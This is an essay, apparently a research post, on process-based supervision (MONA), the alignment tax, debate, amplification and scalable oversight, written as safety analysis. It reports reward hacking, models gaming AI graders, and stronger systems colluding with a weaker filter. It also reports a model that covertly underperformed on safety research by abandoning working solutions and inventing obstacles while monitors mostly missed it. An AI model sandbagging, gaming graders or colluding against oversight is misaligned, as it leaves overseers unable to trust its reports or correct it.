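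The usual example of a move beyond what a person can make sense of in advance is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to find such a move, if it found it at all, because the foresight behind it surprised people. A professional rating the move before the game continued would probably have rated it low, and training would have steered the program away from it.

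### Three costs for the lidar project

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes illustrates how strange it would be to work like this by imagining an employee who believes, every time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge her on that one email. When the world doesn't end, she believes the same thing about the next email. Even a lazy or dishonest employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one cares about the project only as far as her boss would when reading the email.

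Byrnes expects powerful AI to have a very high alignment tax, which is the capability or money a developer gives up by using a safer method. He even doubts that such an agent could do anything significant. He gives three reasons.

First, the auditor hasn't been doing the work. In Byrnes's example, an agent designing an airplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The question may be excellent, but an auditor can't tell unless she knows a lot about the design so far. She also has to prefer it to thousands of similar questions that would get the project nowhere, because the agent itself doesn't care which of them helps.

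How much this matters depends on how many of the agent's proposals are useful. Suppose an auditor approves 95 percent of useful proposals and 5 percent of useless ones. If only 1 proposal in 1,000 is useful, fewer than 2 percent of those she approves will be useful, compared with 83 percent if 1 in 5 is. Language models are trained on a great deal of engineering text before anyone rates their proposals, so the second case seems to fit them better than it fits the reinforcement learner Byrnes has in mind.

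Shah also expects the overseer to see everything the agent has done so far. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, he considers an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but she would then approve going back and is unlikely to make the same mistake again right away. He expects the agent to sometimes click the wrong link but still book the table. A lidar project has a much longer history, though, and reading all of it would take an auditor almost as much work as doing the project again.

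Byrnes's second problem is that the auditor can't be sure what the agent knows. When the agent asks for $225 to buy the laser safety standard, it says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. It may already know how, and be saying this because auditors like careful agents. The auditor can ask herself whether she would be unsure, but each may have worked out things the other hasn't. Suppose a mistake about the limit would cost $10,000. The standard is then worth buying if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 2.25 percentage points. If the auditor judges by her own 30 percent chance of getting the limit wrong, she approves the purchase even when the agent's chance is 1 percent, which is too low to justify it. She can also make the opposite error and refuse to pay for information that she knows by heart but the agent doesn't.

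For a $225 document, the carmaker can solve this by giving the agent a small budget to spend on information without explaining why. That budget wouldn't cover a $2 million crash test. Before running one, the engineer could ask the agent to predict the result and compare its prediction with what her own team expects. The comparison would show her what the agent believes only if the agent answers honestly, which Byrnes thinks nobody should assume.

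Byrnes's last objection is that an agent trained this way won't take good steps, like move 37, when people can't follow the reasons for them. He accepts that long audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss, but he doesn't think they would remove it. He also says the tax might be zero or even negative for the AI systems of 2023, which weren't very good at figuring things out. He worries that his objections may have good answers that he hasn't found.

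### What a person can judge without being able to do it

People can judge many plans that they couldn't have made. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this in the looser version of approval. An engineer who would never have thought of replacing a spinning mirror with a solid part can still see that the solid part has nothing to wear out.

The agent can also work faster and on a larger scale than any person, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that this can make new strategies possible. An engineer with a week to spend might contact five suppliers, while an agent could contact 500, and she would understand why that gets a better price. The agent can pursue new ideas too, as long as it can explain to people why they would work.

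There is a little evidence that agents trained with MONA can surpass their overseer. A reader asked whether it would be simpler to let the overseeing model choose each step itself. One of the researchers replied that the agents' true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model experiments, even though the agent in the loan task started as the same model that judged it. He noted that some of the feedback came from sources other than the overseeing model, such as whether the loan decision was right. In the programming task, the researchers had also told the agent to be a bad programmer, so part of its improvement there was only a return to its normal ability.

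None of this helps with a step whose value nobody can see even after an explanation. How much a developer loses by giving up such steps depends on whether it has another way to find out that they are good.

### When the result can be checked

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture, which is about polynomials, implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system completed a proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that mechanically verifies every step of a proof, accepted it.

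Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case that August, wrote an exposition for their colleagues. They told the company that the proof combined several lines of work "in a rather magical way".

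People therefore understood the plan after it had worked. If an expert had needed to see the promise of each step in advance, the system could have used only ideas that experts already found promising, and those had not produced a proof in 18 years. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof with some more years, so the requirement might have caused a long delay rather than prevented a proof. It would have added almost no protection, since Lean rejects a false argument even if it is clever.

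Other proofs have been harder to follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and Aaronson (2026) reported that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. One settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help and called one of its central constructions "some alien craziness". She probably would not have given that construction a high rating before she knew where it led.

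A certificate covers only the proof. Someone still has to check that the statement given to Lean is the conjecture people care about. Lean also doesn't check what else an agent does during a three-day run, such as whether it takes computing power that it shouldn't. But a developer can deal with that by limiting the agent's access, without understanding the mathematics.

The work of a carmaker is mostly less convenient.

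| Task | What settles whether it worked | When | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | A proof checker | As soon as the proof is finished | Someone may have written down the wrong theorem |
| Increase the sensor's range | Measurements on a test track | Within weeks | The agent may tune the sensor to that track |
| Choose a supplier | Costs and failures | After months or years | A friendly lab can hide the failures |
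| Decide whether to make lidar or buy it | The company's later profits | After years | Nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |
| Decide whether a safety method will work on a much stronger AI | How the stronger AI behaves | After someone has built it | The AI may hide a failure, or the failure may be permanent |

Further down the table, requiring human foresight protects more. It probably also sacrifices less performance, because outcomes there are too rare to train an agent on. The carmaker decides whether to make its own lidar perhaps once in ten years. In practice a developer would use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as quarterly profit, which an agent can raise by cutting the research budget. Requiring human foresight could still sacrifice some performance, since an agent might learn strategy from thousands of simulated companies and apply it well to a real one.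 But then the carmaker would have to trust the simulation, and if the agent's advice were strange, the carmaker would have no quick way to find out whether the simulation was wrong.

### Research on AI safety

Safety research contains both kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten problems that public tests already measure, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's score. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same tests for up to eight hours, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

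On tasks like these, human planning seems to add little, and much of the protection comes from the tests. The researchers also checked that the best methods worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on larger models. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because fixes can be checked with an objective test, whereas an AI's mistakes may go unnoticed when a fallible person has to judge the result.

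frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, would hand any safety task with an easily checked number to AI, even to AI that nobody trusts. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Some questions also resist being turned into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

In other fields too, choosing a question seems to be harder for AI than answering it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. If this holds more widely, a person's help in choosing questions is still worth having, especially since the results of that choice are the hardest to check, but her own judgment is also hardest to test there.

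### People working with stronger machines

In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won a chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the way the amateurs worked with their computers. For some years, people cited the result as evidence that a person and a machine together beat either alone. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves.

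Experiments outside chess had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

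This suggests that keeping a human as the decision-maker sacrifices more performance as AI improves, as we would expect from Christiano's minimum. However, experimenters can only score a decision if they know the right answer. Their results therefore apply to tasks whose outcomes people can check, where a developer has the least reason to insist on human foresight. They provide little evidence about a choice between two safety proposals, or about an AI that has a reason to mislead its partner.

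### Whether competing developers would pay

Byrnes illustrates the tax with two competing teams. The head of Team A insists on approving each step, the head of Team B allows anything that makes the AI more powerful, and the tax is the difference between the two AIs. If the difference is large, Team A may lose its customers before its caution benefits anyone. Christiano set a demanding standard in a later version of his proposal. If developers can automate a task at a certain cost, an approval-directed agent should be able to do the task for not much more, in a way its overseer is happy with.

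Team A can win when reward hacking is common enough to spoil the product. In the programming experiment, the MONA agents had lower training scores but wrote programs that worked better, so a company that noticed would choose them out of self-interest. A reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it works. Shah, who works at an AI company, preferred not to speculate in public, though he said he could suggest improvements to any AI company. He also said there wasn't much serious reward hacking in January 2025, so most developers probably wouldn't want MONA yet.

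The difficult case is an agent that nearly always works well but very occasionally does great harm. Suppose an agent trained on outcomes would earn the carmaker an extra $3 million, with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage, of which the carmaker would have to pay $100 million. The carmaker's expected share of the damage is $1 million, so it gains $2 million on average. But the total expected damage is $5 million, so society as a whole loses $2 million on average. A careful and well-informed carmaker would still choose the agent trained on outcomes, unless a law or a larger liability changed its incentives.

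Farquhar and colleagues hope, in what they call a gamble, that a coalition will form behind AI that is good enough to give people the nice things they want without being as powerful as possible. Such a coalition would be much easier to hold together if little performance were lost by requiring plans to make sense to a person. The main practical reason to give the overseer AI help is that it could reduce this loss.

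### Amplification and debate

Amplification starts with an agent weak enough for the engineer to judge alone. Copies of that agent then assist her. One checks a supplier's accounts, another reads the safety standards and a third looks for faults in the proposal. With their help she can judge a slightly stronger agent, and copies of that agent assist her in the next round. If each round let her judge an agent 20 percent more capable, after ten rounds she could judge one about six times as capable as the first.

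Faults can build up in the same way. If each round has a 5 percent chance of producing assistants that mislead her, and misleading assistants spoil every later round, the chance that all ten rounds go well is about 60 percent. Christiano once recommended passing the strong systems' output through a slightly weaker filter before a person saw it. He later dropped the idea because the strong systems might find ways to communicate with the filter, and its weakness would then no longer guarantee anything.

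Debate gives the overseer two AI assistants that disagree. In the discussion under the MONA post, one participant described how this could work for an agent that writes out long reasoning. A person sees a problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two AIs each argue for a different step until the person is convinced. One might point out that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. A third AI learns to predict the person's verdicts and rates most of the steps. The person should also mark down any leap she can't follow, even if it is correct, and prefer several steps that each make sense.

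This makes her task smaller, because she no longer has to know everything about the lidar project as long as one of the two AIs finds the flaw and can show it to her. The method depends on honest arguments being easier to defend than dishonest ones, and on her hearing both sides. Christiano distinguished between a lie, which the other AI can rebut, and an attack, such as a threat or a break-in to the computer that records her rating, which can succeed before anyone replies.

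Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far such help extends in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score one point for every ten the opponent scores. They used the results of four games to calculate how often oversight would succeed through a chain in which each trusted system supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

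| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances were even lower for larger gaps. Debate did much better than the other games, which supports using it, but a success rate of about one half is far too low for an agent that could do serious harm. The figures suggest that adding links to the chain can't be relied on to make up for a large difference in ability. They shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the games are simple and each has a clear winner, while real overseers could also stop an agent, investigate and try again.

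### Help from someone who knows more

Any helper who knows more than the engineer creates a principal-agent problem, because she can't fully check the helper's work and the helper may want something different from what she wants. Farquhar and colleagues raise this problem with handing the forecast to a prediction market or a research team. The agent's plans then have to make sense to the forecaster, and the engineer has to worry about the forecaster instead of the agent.

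Even an honest forecaster has no incentive to mention the friendly lab behind supplier A's record if it is rewarded only for accuracy. Rewarding it for its reasons as well as its predictions would help, provided that someone else is rewarded for finding flaws in those reasons.

A reader of the blog post suggested letting a trusted but weaker model make the decisions while a stronger one learned to advise it. Another participant answered that if developers also train the weaker model to do the task well, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model recommends, because that works, and will no longer restrain the stronger model. The reader replied that the stronger model would be rewarded only for advice the weaker one approved, so it would have no reason to offer advice that worked but was incomprehensible. That is true early in the stronger model's training, but once the weaker model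 approves everything, its approval no longer separates good advice from impressive nonsense.

When AI helpers rate an AI's steps, the AI can also learn to aim for high ratings rather than good steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from training against AI graders.

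### Can AI judge a research plan?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models choose the better of two research proposals before anyone has carried them out, which is almost exactly the help that an overseer of safety research would need. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers scored them, four to a proposal. The four first scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals between which a confident researcher saw a clear difference.

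The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Nearly every other model was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their ranking means little. But there is no sign here that newer models that are much better at other work have caught up.

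Baig and colleagues found some reasons for the poor scores. The models' stated chance that a proposal was better shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where this applied. Both look like faults that developers can fix. A reader of *TASTE* also noted that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgments.

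The human results are not very reassuring either. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent on judgments that researchers felt strongly about, but only 49 percent across all judgments. The 77 percent figure applies to pairs chosen because they were clear. An overseer who rates ordinary safety proposals alone may therefore add little foresight that a second expert would recognize.

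Suppose the engineer is right 77 percent of the time, her AI helper is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, she is right 83 percent of the time. When they disagree, she is still right 69 percent of the time, so switching to the helper's answer just because it differs would make her less accurate. The helper is still useful for showing her which answers to check again.

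### A helper that holds back

An AI helper may also give an overseer less help than it could. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

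The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The problem for an overseer is the concealment. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. It grew during reinforcement learning, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

OpenAI could detect the difference because it had matched tasks with graded results. Even with such tasks, a tester needs roughly 490 graded items of each kind for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent rate from a 16 percent rate. The lidar engineer has only one project, so if she asks an assistant to look for weaknesses in the agent's plan and it reports none, she can't tell whether it looked hard. She could plant flaws to test the assistant, but that would test it only on problems she already understands.

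### Whether the overseer is still planning

Suppose one assistant tells the engineer that supplier A has a 60 percent chance of success and supplier B has a 40 percent chance. Another tells her that the lab that tests A's sensors has never failed one, while other labs fail one in eight. She can confirm the second report with a few phone calls, and she will then rate A lower for a reason she has checked herself, so the second assistant has extended her own planning. If she copies the first assistant's numbers into her ratings, that assistant has done the planning for her, and the agent will learn from predictions that nobody at the carmaker has examined.

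AI help can therefore raise Christiano's limit wherever a helper can turn its knowledge into something the person can check. For example, a helper can find a flaw in a proof, a false claim in a proposal or a suspicious test record. Debate is a sensible way to organize this work. The helper still chooses which facts to show her, so she needs at least one other helper with a reason to show her the rest.

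For choices of direction, present evidence suggests that AI help does not restore what is lost. The best model in TASTE was a worse judge than the people it would advise, so an overseer who relied on it would hand over her planning and get worse plans. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would give an overseer their judgment much faster and more cheaply, but it would share their limits. A model with better judgment would sometimes disagree with them, and on this test each disagreement would count as a mistake.
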